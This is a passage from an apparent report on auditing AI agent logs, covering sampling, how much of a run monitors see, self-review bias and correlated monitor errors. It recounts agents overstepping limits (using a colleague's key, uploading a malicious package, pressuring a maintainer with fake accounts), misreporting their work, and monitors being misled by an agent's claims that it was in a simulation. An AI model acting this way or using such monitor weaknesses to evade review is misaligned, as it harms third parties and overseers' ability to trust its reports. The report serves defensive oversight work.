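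*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to 20,574 real sessions with coding agents. It used GPT-5.4 to find places where a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. After a second pass removed poorly supported cases, 16,118 remained. About 38% of these involved the agent breaking an explicit instruction, and 23% involved it misreporting its own work. Around 90% made extra work for the developer or reduced their trust but did no irreversible damage. The paper also cites a finding that users push back in 41% of turns, so selecting every run with a complaint would hardly narrow an auditor's search.

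The second pass discarded some cases because GPT-5.4 had objected to something the developer had not. That makes sense in a study of what developers experience, but an auditor looking for harm should keep those cases. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves out problems the developer never mentions. In the billing case, the developer got a passing test and would have had no reason to complain.

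### Harm that looks normal

Comparing groups doesn't reveal harm that is equally common in all of them. If all 15 models had copied from Commit0's version history equally often, the subtraction would have given zero. Comparing periods can also miss harm that was already there in the earlier one. Slow growth is hard to spot too, because a behaviour that becomes 10% more common each month barely changes the map from one month to the next, even though it triples in a year. Auditors should therefore compare each month with a fixed baseline as well as with the month before.

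A harmful run can also consist of ordinary steps. The billing agent searched some files, copied one and ran a test, and all three actions could land in crowded parts of the map. The same problem arises when the setting makes harm look normal, as in Anthropic's Mythos 5 incident, which happened during a hacking exercise where attacks were expected.

Hodoscope's summaries would make the billing case even harder to spot. The summariser is instructed to leave out file names and the content of successful results, so the summary of step 4 might be "copied a file from storage, for restoring missing test data". That summary would omit whose key the agent used and that the folder held real customers' invoices.

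Putting all the names back would create false clusters, because rare words pull unrelated summaries together. It would be better to record a few facts separately, such as whether the agent used its own credentials and whether the target was on its permitted list. The auditor could then compare groups by those facts as well as by their position on the map.

### Rare but harmless work

Many unusual runs are harmless. If a company adopts a new database, the commands for moving data into it may form next month's largest new cluster. A new model may simply debug differently. Husain and Shankar (2025) warn in *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?* that extreme values, such as a very slow response or a large number of tool calls, may have nothing to do with quality.

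Reviewers can often explain a cluster after reading a few examples, but the runs they haven't read may still include harmful ones. If they read five random runs from a cluster of 2,000 and find no harm, the 95% upper bound on the share of harmful runs is still 45%. Runs in a dismissed cluster should therefore remain eligible for random and risk-weighted selection.

### Splitting one review budget

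Husain and Shankar recommend including some random runs in every batch and say finding the right mix of methods takes experimentation. The split below is this report's illustration, not an established standard. It uses the earlier company's million runs and 10,000 reviews, with 80 of the 100 harmful runs in the high-risk group of 20,000. It again assumes reviewers recognise every harmful run they read.

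| Selection | Reviews | Where they go | Harmful runs found on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3,000 | All million runs | 0.3 |
| Risk-weighted | 6,000 | The high-risk group | 24 |
| Anomaly-based | 1,000 | Ten runs from each of 100 new or fast-growing clusters | Unknown |

Risk-weighted selection gets the most reviews because it finds one harmful run for every 250 reviews. The random sample finds almost no harmful runs, but it can reveal common problems that the other methods miss. It also puts an upper bound on the number of harmful runs, which is about 1,000 in the million if all 3,000 random reviews are clean. Cutting the sample to 1,500 would double that bound.

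Anomaly-based selection gets the smallest share of reviews because the evidence for it comes from misbehaviour that was fairly common. Its findings, like those from tips, also can't go into the estimate of total harm. But ten runs are often enough to work out what a cluster contains, so 1,000 reviews can cover many clusters.

If a cluster turns out to be harmful, the auditor should make it a stratum of its own and take the extra reviews from the risk-weighted share. The vectors can help the auditor find similar runs elsewhere. Husain and Shankar describe a set-up in which an agent groups the logs, watches for new labels from reviewers, and then looks for similar cases. OpenAI's related method, LASER, chooses data for safety evaluations by combining reasoning models with simple classifiers that work on vectors.

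The split should change with circumstances. When a company introduces a new model, it can compare the model's behavior with the old one's, but it has little history for rating risk. Moving 1,000 reviews from risk-weighted to anomaly-based selection for the first month would mean missing about four of the 24 expected findings. A company auditing its agents for the first time should choose more logs at random, since it doesn't yet know which signals are worth following.

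A team that can read only 50 runs a week could use the same proportions, with 15 random reviews, 30 risk-weighted and 5 anomaly-based. Five anomaly-based reviews are enough for only one or two clusters, so the team should choose the clusters that have grown most. After a year it would have 780 random reviews, and if all of them were clean, the upper bound on the rate of harmful runs would be about 0.4%.

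## Choosing what the reviewer is shown

After selecting a run, the auditor has to decide how much of its log the reviewer will read. Leaving parts out saves money but can hide harm. Showing the reviewer everything can also hide harm. For example, in one of Anthropic's 2026 incidents, a monitor flagged about 50 times as many actions when it could not read the agent's reasoning as when it could.

The table compares the options for an invented run of 100 steps. The instructions take up 2,000 tokens, and each step adds 300 tokens of reasoning, a 200-token tool call and a 500-token result.

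| What the reviewer reads | Tokens | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The final report | Under 1,000 | Anything the agent left out |
| Instructions and tool calls | 22,000 | Why the agent acted and what its commands did |
| Every reply (reasoning and tool calls) | 50,000 | What the user allowed and what the tools returned |
| The whole run without reasoning | 72,000 | Intentions that no action reveals |
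| The whole run | 102,000 | Details buried in a long text, or explained away by the agent |
| Ten-step windows overlapping by five, each with the instructions | 228,000 | Links between distant steps |
| Single steps, each with the instructions | 300,000 | Harm that depends on several steps |
| Every reply with everything before it | 5.2 million | The same as the whole run |

A company pays the cost in the last row if it reviews every exchange with its prompt, because each prompt repeats the conversation so far. Reusing stored computation for the repeated text can make this much cheaper. Checking every call can also be cheap if the reviewer sees very little. Anthropic reports that its auto-mode classifier, which reads only the user's messages and the tool calls, adds a small number of tokens per call.

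### Output alone or prompt and output

Reading only the agent's final report takes the least effort, but it is the weakest form of review. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes coding agents that say something works when they had no way to check it, leave out errors that appeared in their tool results, or claim to have done work they never did. The log records what actually happened, but a reviewer who reads only the report has no more information than the user had.

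One of Anthropic's offline monitors reads the agent's full reply in each exchange but not the prompt. In the billing case, it would see the agent look for another key and use one, but not which permissions the developer had granted, so it could not tell whether the developer had told the agent to use that key. Reading only the reply is reasonable for a first review but a poor basis for a final judgment.

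Even a reviewer who sees the prompt can misjudge what the user allowed. Anthropic points out that in a sub-agent's log, the main agent's instruction appears where the user's message would be, so the task looks fully authorised. An auditor should therefore attach the user's original request to every sub-agent log.

A prompt can also make the reviewer react to the task rather than the agent's actions. Anthropic ran three of its incidents through the classifiers that normally stop customers from using Claude for hacking. The classifiers triggered within the first 7,000 tokens each time, probably because the instructions described an offensive exercise. When Anthropic scored only the actions, the classifiers still flagged more than 40% of the turns in each run, including many from before the model reached the public internet. They would have stopped the attacks, but in an audit of hacking exercises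 they would flag harmless runs too.

*Agent Safety From Within* (2026) found a similar problem with a detector that reads a model's internal states. In one run, a patient asked an agent to adjust a neural implant, and the detector's score passed the alarm threshold before the agent had done anything. The same signal also appears in runs where the agent later refuses.

### Actions with or without the reasoning

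*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues) tested a monitor that saw only the agent's chain of thought, only its actions and answers, or everything. The monitor's score was its recall multiplied by the share of negative cases it correctly left unflagged, so random guessing scores 0.25 and a perfect monitor scores 1. The monitor did clearly better with only the chain of thought than with only the actions and answers, and it generally did best when it saw everything. Longer reasoning tended to make the agent easier to monitor.

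Some of these tests are about why a model did something, such as whether a hint changed its answer. That is hard to tell from its actions, so the results probably overstate how much an auditor needs the reasoning to spot a deleted backup. In other tests, the agent's tools failed and it lied about finishing the task. Guan and colleagues found that the reasoning in some of these runs didn't reveal the lie, and they suggest that such a simple lie doesn't require any reasoning.

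For auto mode, however, Anthropic found that the classifier did worse on real overeager actions when it also saw the agent's messages and tool results. Anthropic says the extra text made the transcript harder to follow and let the agent's own account sway the verdict. A version that read only tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

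The type of harm may explain much of the difference. An agent that knows it is cheating may write down its plan, whereas an overeager agent writes down a justification for its action.

Leaving out tool results can also make an action harder to judge. If a user asks an agent to cancel "my job", a reviewer who sees only the cancellation cannot tell whether the agent looked up the job's identifier or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation in auto mode because tool results can contain hostile instructions aimed at any model that reads them. An offline monitor that reads tool results faces the same risk, but an auditor often needs them to establish what happened.

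An agent's reasoning can also leave out what influenced it. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) gave models the same biasing detail either as a casual aside or in an instruction to act on it and conceal having done so. The aside still changed the models' behaviour, but monitors detected its influence less often than the instruction's, by 41 to 46 percentage points in two of the four settings and by 11 points in a third. Tests that order an agent to misbehave may therefore exaggerate how much its reasoning will reveal in ordinary work, where it may misbehave without being told to, as the billing agent did when it took a colleague's key.

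*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) studied models whose training rewarded something other than the intended behaviour. The models cheated in their output, while their reasoning either appeared to follow the rules or shrank to almost nothing. The monitor's main error was failing to flag these runs. A better monitor cannot extract information that the reasoning doesn't contain, and replacing GPT-4.1 mini with the more capable GPT-5.6 Luna raised two versions of the score used by Guan and colleagues by only 0.09 and 0.12 on average.

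### Replaying the incidents

In September 2026, Anthropic published the results of running three of its incidents through its monitors. The offline pipeline used a Claude Opus 4.8 monitor followed by a filter.

| Model in the incident | Offline monitor with reasoning | Offline monitor without reasoning | Actions auto mode would have blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Flagged about 1% of actions | Flagged about 50% | 66% |
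| Claude Opus 4.7 | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | No figure published | 55% |
| Internal research model | Caught the incident | Flagged nothing | 7% |

Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to treat its actions as permitted. Anthropic concludes that the monitor would probably have missed the incident. A 1% flag rate would hardly have stood out, since an earlier Anthropic monitor flagged about 1% of ordinary internal traffic.

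Reasoning had the opposite effect in the internal model's run. The monitor caught the harm only because the model noticed and described it. Without that text, the monitor flagged nothing, perhaps because the rest of the transcript did not make the harm clear. The detection may have been lucky, since the model backed off again only about 5.5% of the time when Anthropic resumed the run from the point where it had first done so. If the model had continued without describing the harm, the monitor would probably have flagged nothing.

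Auto mode also did badly on the internal model's run. Anthropic suggests this was because the run looked unusually like a normal hacking exercise, which the classifier is instructed not to block. Removing the agent's reasoning does not help if the reviewer's instructions allow the behaviour.

These are only three incidents, all from hacking exercises, so the percentages are weak evidence about other work. But the incidents show that neither version of the log is always safer. Mythos 5's reasoning was readable, yet it misled the monitor. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) points out that readable, faithful reasoning is useful only if a monitor can use it to detect dangerous behaviour.

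Claude's statements about its beliefs had misled people as well. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, partly because Claude kept calling the internet a simulation. The company later said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

But the same reasoning contained a strong lead. Before uploading its malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, Mythos 5 wrote that the site's bot protection looked like the real internet. It wrote that an upload to the real PyPI would be an attack and not acceptable, then concluded that the site was probably simulated. A careful reviewer would check that conclusion, because by the model's own account the upload was unacceptable if the site was real.

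Auditors can instruct the reviewer, for each serious action, to list the claims that would excuse it, such as "this is a test" or "the user agreed", and to look for evidence for these claims outside the agent's reasoning. If there is none, the reviewer should flag the action, however confident the agent sounded.

### Reading each run twice

An auditor can also have the monitor read each run once with the reasoning and once without it, and flag the run if either reading raises a concern. In the replay, this would have caught all three incidents. A single reading would have missed the Mythos 5 incident if it included the reasoning, or the internal model's incident if it didn't.

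For the invented 100-step run, the two readings take 102,000 and 72,000 tokens. Together they use about 71% more tokens than reading the whole run once.

Withholding the reasoning from the reviewer can make a flag much more likely in a run like Mythos 5's, which had 1,881 actions. If a company sampled 0.2% of those actions, the chance of at least one flag would be about 4% with the reasoning shown and 85% without it. This assumes that the flag rates from the replay apply evenly throughout the run.

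Across all traffic, the gain depends on whether the readings with and without the reasoning miss the same harmful runs. In the earlier example of a million runs, 100 of them harmful, a monitor catches 80 and raises about 10,000 mistaken flags. Suppose that without the reasoning it catches 60 and raises 20,000 mistaken flags, because it no longer has access to innocent explanations.

| Rule for flagging a run | Harmful runs flagged | Mistaken flags |
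|---|---|---|
| Flagged with reasoning | 80 | 10,000 |
| Flagged without reasoning | 60 | 20,000 |
| Flagged in either reading | 80 to 100 | 20,000 to 30,000 |
| Flagged in both readings | 40 to 60 | 0 to 10,000 |

Accepting a flag from either reading would at least double the mistaken flags and find at most 20 more harmful runs. Requiring both readings to agree would cut the mistaken flags but would also have discarded the Mythos 5 and internal model incidents.

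An auditor who can't afford to read every run will usually find more harm by spending extra money on reading more runs than on rereading the same ones. Suppose 100 of the runs are harmful, one reading catches 80% of the harmful runs it covers, and the budget allows for reading either 10% of all runs twice or 17% once. Reading 17% once would find about 14 of the harmful runs, while reading 10% twice would find between eight and ten.

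This reverses if a single reading misses almost all harm of some kind, as it did in the Mythos 5 case. A sensible compromise is for the monitor to read twice both every run in a high-risk group it already covers fully and a random 5% of the runs it reads elsewhere. The random part adds only about 3.5% to the cost of reading those other runs. People should examine a sample of the runs on which the two readings disagree, since these show what the monitor misses when it reads the usual version of the log.

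### Whole runs, windows and single calls

A long run can change how a reviewer interprets each piece of evidence. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the model's incident without the rest of the transcript, and the copies judged 79% of the results to be probably from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised the evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions.

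An auditor can use this by showing a reviewer one tool result at a time and asking a narrow question, such as whether a server looks real. The experiment does not show how often the fresh copies would mistake a good simulation for a real system, so a person should check the answers. A single result also can't show whether the agent had permission to access the system.

Windows keep more context, but a ten-step window from Opus 4.7's attack would still have left out the name of the fictional target. Attaching the original instructions would have let a reviewer compare that name with the real company's. The auditor should also attach any later user messages, because users sometimes grant or withdraw permission partway through a task.

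Splitting a run into windows gives the reviewer more chances to make a mistake. The 100-step run has 19 overlapping windows. If the reviewer wrongly flags 1% of harmless windows and its errors are independent, it will flag about 17% of harmless runs. If it reviews each of the 100 steps separately with the same error rate, it will flag about 63%. To wrongly flag only 1% of harmless runs, it could flag only about one harmless window in 1,900. Errors in overlapping windows are unlikely to be fully independent, so the auditor should measure the false-positive rate on whole runs.

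The point at which the reviewer stops reading can also change the verdict. *Agent Safety From Within* showed a harmful run step by step to AgentDoG-4B, a model that scores agent runs for safety. The model gave the run 1.00, the most dangerous score possible, after reading the user's request, then 0.00 when the agent searched a note, and 1.00 again when the agent retrieved the contents. In a retrospective audit, the reviewer has no reason to stop partway because the rest of the run is already in the log.

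### Extracting the facts before judging

A reviewer who reads the whole run has all the context but may lose track of it. Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Paranoid Monitors*, using simulated runs in which an agent reads a user's emails and pays her friends what she owes them. They lengthened the runs with irrelevant email and file searches and made matched harmful and harmless versions. Some agents paid a slightly misspelled address or the wrong person. Others split a forbidden payment into smaller ones or spent money meant for something else.

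The monitor saw the tool calls and results, but not the agent's reasoning, and rated each run from 1 to 5 for suspicion. The researchers measured the suspicion gap:

Δ = average score of harmful runs − average score of harmless runs

A useful monitor should give harmful runs much higher suspicion scores than harmless ones. In runs longer than 30,000 tokens, standard monitors rated harmless runs as more suspicious than harmful ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gap had almost disappeared in runs longer than 50,000 tokens. Changing the alarm threshold would not help with these runs, because the scores no longer separate the two groups.

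Yang and colleagues' remedy is to have one model read the whole run and extract the relevant facts into a ledger without judging them, and have another model judge only those facts. In the billing case, a ledger of credentials would put the login's permissions next to the colleague's key that the agent found and the command in which the agent used that key. With the ledger, the gap rose above 1.5 for most kinds of violation in runs of more than 50,000 tokens.

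The improvement may not come entirely from the ledger. The ordinary monitor's prompt said that actions without explicit authorisation were not suspicious, although the test violations were payments that nobody had authorised. The ledger's judge had specific safety rules, and Yang and colleagues wrote a separate extraction prompt for each kind of violation. But the ordinary monitor's prompt stayed the same as the runs grew longer, so its instructions alone cannot explain why it got worse, especially on misspelled addresses and split payments. An auditor looking for an unknown kind of harm wouldn't know which facts the extraction prompts should request.

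Separating facts from judgment also avoided a problem with refusals. When asked to judge runs with split payments, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused every time for runs of up to 40,000 tokens and at least 80% of the time for longer ones. Yang and colleagues think it mistook the review for a request to help with money laundering. An auditor has to count refused runs as unreviewed, because a program that records only flags would list them as clean.

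The neutral wording that prevented refusals sometimes hid the danger from the judge. Some split payments received lower suspicion scores because the ledger listed the transfers without making the pattern clear. The oldest small model, Claude Haiku 3.5, also improved little on the harder kinds of violation.

All seven models in the study came from the Claude 3.5 to 4.5 families, and newer models may handle 50,000 tokens better. But real runs can be far longer. At 1,000 tokens per step, a run as long as Mythos 5's would contain nearly two million tokens.

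A ledger reduces reading mainly when the auditor applies several sets of rules to the same run, because each check covers only a few thousand tokens. It reduces the initial reading little, since a model still has to read the whole run to write it. If the judge clears a high-risk run, the auditor should still check part of the raw log for facts the ledger left out.

### Linking distant steps

*TRACE* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways evidence can be spread across a long run. It can be sparse, with a few revealing steps among many harmless ones. It can be delayed, so that an early clue matters only after a later action. It can be compositional, so that steps that look safe separately are dangerous together. The evidence in the billing run is both delayed and compositional, because the key in step 4 is a problem only because of the permissions in step 1.

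TRACE uses two copies of the same language model. The first, the Compressor, reads the whole run and condenses it into 16 vectors. Hong and colleagues train it using only a label for each run, safe or unsafe, so it has to learn which details matter. The second, the Reader, estimates the probability that the run is unsafe. It receives both the vectors and the complete run, because compression can discard a detail that changes the verdict.

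Hong and colleagues compared TRACE with MAGE, a method that updates a written memory as it moves through the run. MAGE can overwrite a weak early clue before a later step shows why it was important. On ASSEBench, a test of agent safety, TRACE caught 85% to 89% of unsafe runs, depending on the underlying model, while MAGE caught 70% to 81%. On LongSafety, which tests longer conversations, MAGE's score fell from 78% to 55% as the text grew, while TRACE's fell from 79% to 76%. On R-Judge, which has shorter runs, ordinary training on labelled examples worked almost as well as TRACE.

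TRACE has two practical drawbacks for an audit. It needs labelled unsafe runs for training, and a company may have very few. A person also can't read the 16 vectors to find out which steps led to the verdict.

*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) presents a method that needs no training and keeps the evidence readable. It groups pieces of the log into behaviours, links each piece to its source, and arranges the behaviours in a graph that shows how they relate. In software-engineering tests with eight models, monitors in most settings were better at identifying important decisions and locating the evidence for them when they used the graph than when they read the original log. A human reviewer can follow the links to the original steps and check a monitor's verdict without reading the entire run.

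## Using a separate reviewer model or the agent's own model

The monitor that accepted Mythos 5's claim to be in a simulation ran on Claude Opus 4.8, a different model from the same developer, so using a separate reviewer did not prevent that mistake. There is still good evidence that a model judges its own work too kindly in some set-ups. An auditor therefore has to decide which model reads the logs and in what conversation.

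| Who reviews the run | Main attraction | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent, in the same conversation | Costs least, because the company can reuse stored computation | Everything that led the agent to act is still in its context |
| A fresh copy of the agent's model | Understands the work as well as the agent does | Has the same blind spots and might protect another copy |
| Another model from the same developer | Can be stronger than the agent, or older and different | Probably shares much of the agent's training |
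| A model from another developer | Has the least reason to protect the agent | May need access to confidential logs, and can still make the same mistakes |

### Asking the agent about its own run

The simplest self-review is to ask the agent a follow-up question at the end of a run, such as "Did you do anything you weren't allowed to do?" Anthropic tried similar questions on its 2026 incidents, pausing the transcripts at many points to ask the model whether its actions might affect real systems.

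Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to uploading its malicious package, it acknowledged possible real-world effects in up to 88% of its answers. The share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400. It rose again, to about 30%, only after the software condensed the conversation a second time. An auditor would therefore have got the least honest answers while the harm was happening.

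Mythos 5 also admitted possible harm more often when told that its answer was a private note (27% of the time) than in ordinary follow-ups (13%). When it admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was carrying on, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%.

Opus 4.7 did better when pressed. When asked whether it was authorised to access the real company's system, it said yes 75% of the time. When asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, it admitted every time that the authorisation did not cover this. Because a yes-or-no question about permission tends to get a yes, auditors should ask any reviewer to point to the permission in the log.

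The UK AI Security Institute compared a model's answers with its behaviour more directly. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied the worst run from the institute's own July incident, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. They added facts to the model's own summary of its work so far, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. From each edited summary, they either let the model continue the task with simulated tools or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

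When asked about an attack, with about four facts added, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. When it continued the task instead, it attacked in every sample, even with 16 facts added. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in situations where, when asked separately, they answered that an attack would harm real people. The seventh, Opus 5.5, didn't attack.

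This is encouraging for auditors because it suggests that a model can recognise harm when its only job is to judge, even if it would have caused the same harm while working. But the researchers had to add facts to the summary to get those answers. The result also depended on the question. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their behaviour.

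All the models also gave some bad reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5, for example, inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained an instruction file for AI coding assistants, although human developers use such files too. Järviniemi and colleagues found no clearly invalid arguments for the maintainer being real. Auditors should expect that errors in a model's explanation of its own run will tend to excuse what the model did.

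### Different models questioned about the same run

Anthropic asked nine models whether the reasoning in its incident transcripts was biased. On the transcript of Mythos 5's own run, Mythos 5 said the reasoning was biased about 23% of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 said so nearly every time. Results on the other transcripts make it harder to conclude from this that a model can't judge itself.

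Mythos 5 acknowledged bias only about 37% of the time when questioned about the internal research model's run, and Opus 4.8 did no better, although neither had produced the run. In a separate test, Anthropic questioned the internal research model about its own reasoning. It acknowledged at least some bias in every answer, and in 28% of answers it also reversed its earlier conclusion and accepted that the internet was real. Mythos 5's low rate therefore seems to be partly a trait of Mythos 5 and not only an effect of judging its own work.

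Opus 4.8 was also among the models least likely to classify the systems in the Mythos 5 and internal model runs as real, which may help explain why a monitor built on it was so easy to persuade. A company that picks a reviewer only because it is a different model could easily pick one that reviews worse than the agent's own model.

Anthropic warns that a model may answer differently about its own actions than about another model's. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 might be less frank about a run they had produced. How often a model admits bias is also an imperfect measure of its judgment, since a model that agreed with every accusation would score 100%. An auditor also has to ask the model about unbiased runs to find out whether it is a good judge.

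### Moving the same model to a fresh conversation

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) examines the effect of the conversation separately from the effect of the model, across ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In one experiment, a model wrote a patch for a real software bug and then rated how likely the patch was to be correct. The project's own tests showed whether it worked.

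The researchers varied where the patch appeared. In the baseline, a user presented it in a new conversation. In the other versions, the model rated the patch in the same reply in which it wrote it, or in its next reply. The researchers measured performance with AUROC, the chance that a working patch gets a higher rating than a broken one. Random ratings score 0.5 and perfect ratings score 1.

| Where the model rated its own patch | AUROC |
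|---|---|
| In a new conversation | 0.99 |
| In its next reply | 0.92 |
| In the same reply | 0.89 |

The model ranked a broken patch above a working one about 1% of the time in a new conversation and 11% of the time in the same reply. Ratings rose more for broken patches than for working ones, which made the two harder to tell apart. In another test, hidden instructions in the code had led the model to write an insecure patch. The model was up to five times as likely to approve that patch when it judged it inside the same conversation.

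Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when the conversation presented the leak as the model's own action. Letting a model reason more did not consistently help.

Telling the model who had written the patch made little difference. In a new conversation, its average ratings after "you wrote this" and "another model wrote this" were within about half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. The bias came from presenting the patch in the conversation as something the model had already done, and it was strongest when the model really had written the patch.

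Khullar and colleagues point out that this can make a bad monitor pass its tests. When the reviewer rated another model's patches, it scored 0.99 even in the formats that presented it as the author. A company that tests its self-reviewer on a stored set of other models' mistakes would find almost nothing wrong with the reviewer, so the test set has to include work by the reviewer's own model.

The researchers studied only short tasks, not long agent runs or runs whose earlier parts the software had condensed. Anthropic's follow-up questions suggest that the problem could be worse in those runs, since Mythos 5 became much less willing to admit harm over hundreds of actions. As described earlier, fresh copies of Mythos 5 did much better when they saw its tool results one at a time. Fresh copies of the internal research model also did better. In the original run, the model read 31% of the evidence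 it collected on whether the internet was real as pointing to a real system, while fresh copies read 66% of it that way.

A fresh copy loses some of this advantage if it reads the whole log, because the log includes the agent's arguments. But starting a new conversation still improves the review and takes little effort, and there is no good reason to use the agent's verdict on itself as the main review. The agent's answers can still help reviewers decide which runs to read. If an agent admits at the end of a run that it used a key nobody gave it, a person should read that run.

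### Whether models prefer their own work

By 2024, researchers had shown that GPT-4 could recognise its own writing and that this ability was linked to a preference for that writing. The preference is hard to measure because the model's own answer may actually be better. *Beyond the Surface* and a later paper on "narcissist" judges address this problem in different ways.

*Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the score a judge gives its own answers with a trusted reference score for the same answers. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) also looks at how the judge treats answers from another model of similar ability. Suppose a judge picks its own wrong answer over a better one 60% of the time. If it also picks the other model's equally wrong answer 55% of the time, only five percentage points are self-preference, and the rest is poor judgement on hard questions.

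Some of the effect seems to be real. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) cites studies in which models still favoured their own judgements, and those of other models in the same family, after the researchers controlled for quality. Using another model from the same developer as the reviewer may therefore not remove the bias.

The evidence is mixed on whether author labels bias AI reviewers. *The Quiet Bundling*, an article about coding agents, describes a test in which Claude and OpenAI's Codex graded 25 pieces of code with randomly assigned author labels. The test found no meaningful sign that either favoured code labelled as its own company's, and both slightly preferred code labelled as human. By contrast, *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) argues that naming the author can push a judge's verdict in either direction. Auditors can avoid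 this possible bias by removing the agent's model name from what the reviewer reads and keeping it in the audit record.

In most of these experiments, a judge compares or grades answers, whereas an auditor checks whether one run contains something harmful. A model could prefer its own prose and still recognise that it had deleted a customer's backups. The patch experiments are closer to an audit, and their results suggest that a fresh conversation removes most of the leniency on simple tasks.

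### The debate over OpenAI's monitor

OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents started a public argument about whether to use a separate reviewer model or the agent's own. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a system built on GPT-5.4 Thinking that reads the agents' tool calls and reasoning after each session and sends suspicious cases to people. When the agent also runs on GPT-5.4, another copy of the same model reviews its work.

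A reader asked OpenAI why anyone should trust a model to monitor copies of itself. If the newest model began to scheme, meaning that it secretly pursued its own goals, a copy of it might deliberately not report it. An OpenAI employee who works on the system agreed that this was a concern and that the company needed to measure collusion. He argued that relying mainly on the most powerful models still made sense, and added that several monitors, including older models, read every run.

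His main reason was that the misbehaviour OpenAI had seen was mostly an obsession with finishing the task or appearing to. The argument is a good one for that kind of misbehaviour, because an agent that breaks a rule to make a test pass isn't trying to protect other agents, and a copy assigned to find broken rules can finish its own task by reporting the violation. The argument fails if every copy of the model shares a lasting goal, because the reviewing copy would then have a reason not to report the violation.

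Another reason to use a strong reviewer is that it catches more cheating. In the Hodoscope experiments described earlier, GPT-5.4-mini caught more than twice as many cheating runs as the older GPT-4.1. A weak reviewer that never went easy on the agent would miss far more cheating than a strong one that occasionally did.

There is less evidence about collusion. Anthropic has published case studies of models acting against a user's instructions, including one model protecting another and an agent mislabelling a transcript. These show that such behaviour can happen, but not how often. Khullar and colleagues add that leniency can look like collusion in models that are very unlikely to be scheming. A monitor that excuses its own copies has a serious fault whatever the cause, but the fault alone doesn't show that the model did it on purpose.

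According to Tarre, OpenAI's monitor flagged every case that employees had reported. This is only weak evidence against this worry, because a person had already noticed each of those cases. A better test would use harmful runs by GPT-5.4 that nobody had noticed or that the model had tried to hide. The OpenAI employee said testing the monitor against deliberate evasion was a high priority.

Adding older models is a sensible precaution, because a model trained before a new fault appeared is less likely to have it. The benefit of adding small recent models is less clear. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that developers often train them to imitate large models, so they might inherit the same misalignment.

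### How much a second reviewer adds

Suppose reviewer A misses 20% of harmful runs, reviewer B misses 30%, and a run is escalated if either flags it. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%, of harmful runs. If B misses every harmful run that A misses, both miss 20%, and B adds only mistaken flags.

Real pairs usually fall somewhere between. If a and b are the two miss rates and φ is the correlation between the misses, the share that both miss is:

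a·b + φ·√(a(1 − a)·b(1 − b))

| Correlation between misses | Missed by both, out of 100 harmful runs | Extra runs found by adding B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 6 | 14 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 5 |
| 0.76 (full overlap) | 20 | 0 |

The correlation can't exceed 0.76 here because the two reviewers have different miss rates. It can be negative if each reviewer tends to catch what the other misses, and the share that both miss would then be below 6%.

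Language models tend to make the same mistakes even when different companies built them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 forecasting questions. The correlations between models ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.77, while those between human forecasters were about 0.1 to 0.3. If reviewers' misses were as closely correlated as the models' errors, the second reviewer in the example would add nothing. If they were only as correlated as the human forecasters' errors, the pair would miss between 8% and 11% of harmful runs. This is only a rough guide, because forecasting errors vary in size, whereas a reviewer either catches a harmful run or misses it.

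*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined 349 models on one set of questions and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong, they agreed more often if they were more accurate or had shared characteristics. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. Using a reviewer model from another developer therefore doesn't guarantee that it will make different errors from the agent's own model.

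None of these tests used agent logs, and an auditor needs to interpret agreement on wrong answers carefully. If reviewers can only answer "harmful" or "harmless", two that are wrong about a harmful run will always agree, because both must have called it harmless. The auditor therefore needs to know how often they are wrong about the same runs.

A test on law questions suggests how often one model is right where another is wrong, and shows why the rule for combining verdicts matters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put the same questions to 15 models. The best model answered 90.5% correctly, while a majority vote of all 15 got only 84.3%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, which means that some other model had the right answer to about five in six of the questions the best model got wrong, though some of those answers may have been lucky guesses.

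For an audit, this is an argument against majority voting. If one older monitor flags a harmful run and four newer ones clear it, a majority vote discards the only correct verdict. Sending every run with at least one flag to the next stage keeps that verdict but also passes on more false flags. Several monitors can produce many false flags, so a company may want to have a model read runs with only one flag more closely before they reach a person.

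### Picking the pair

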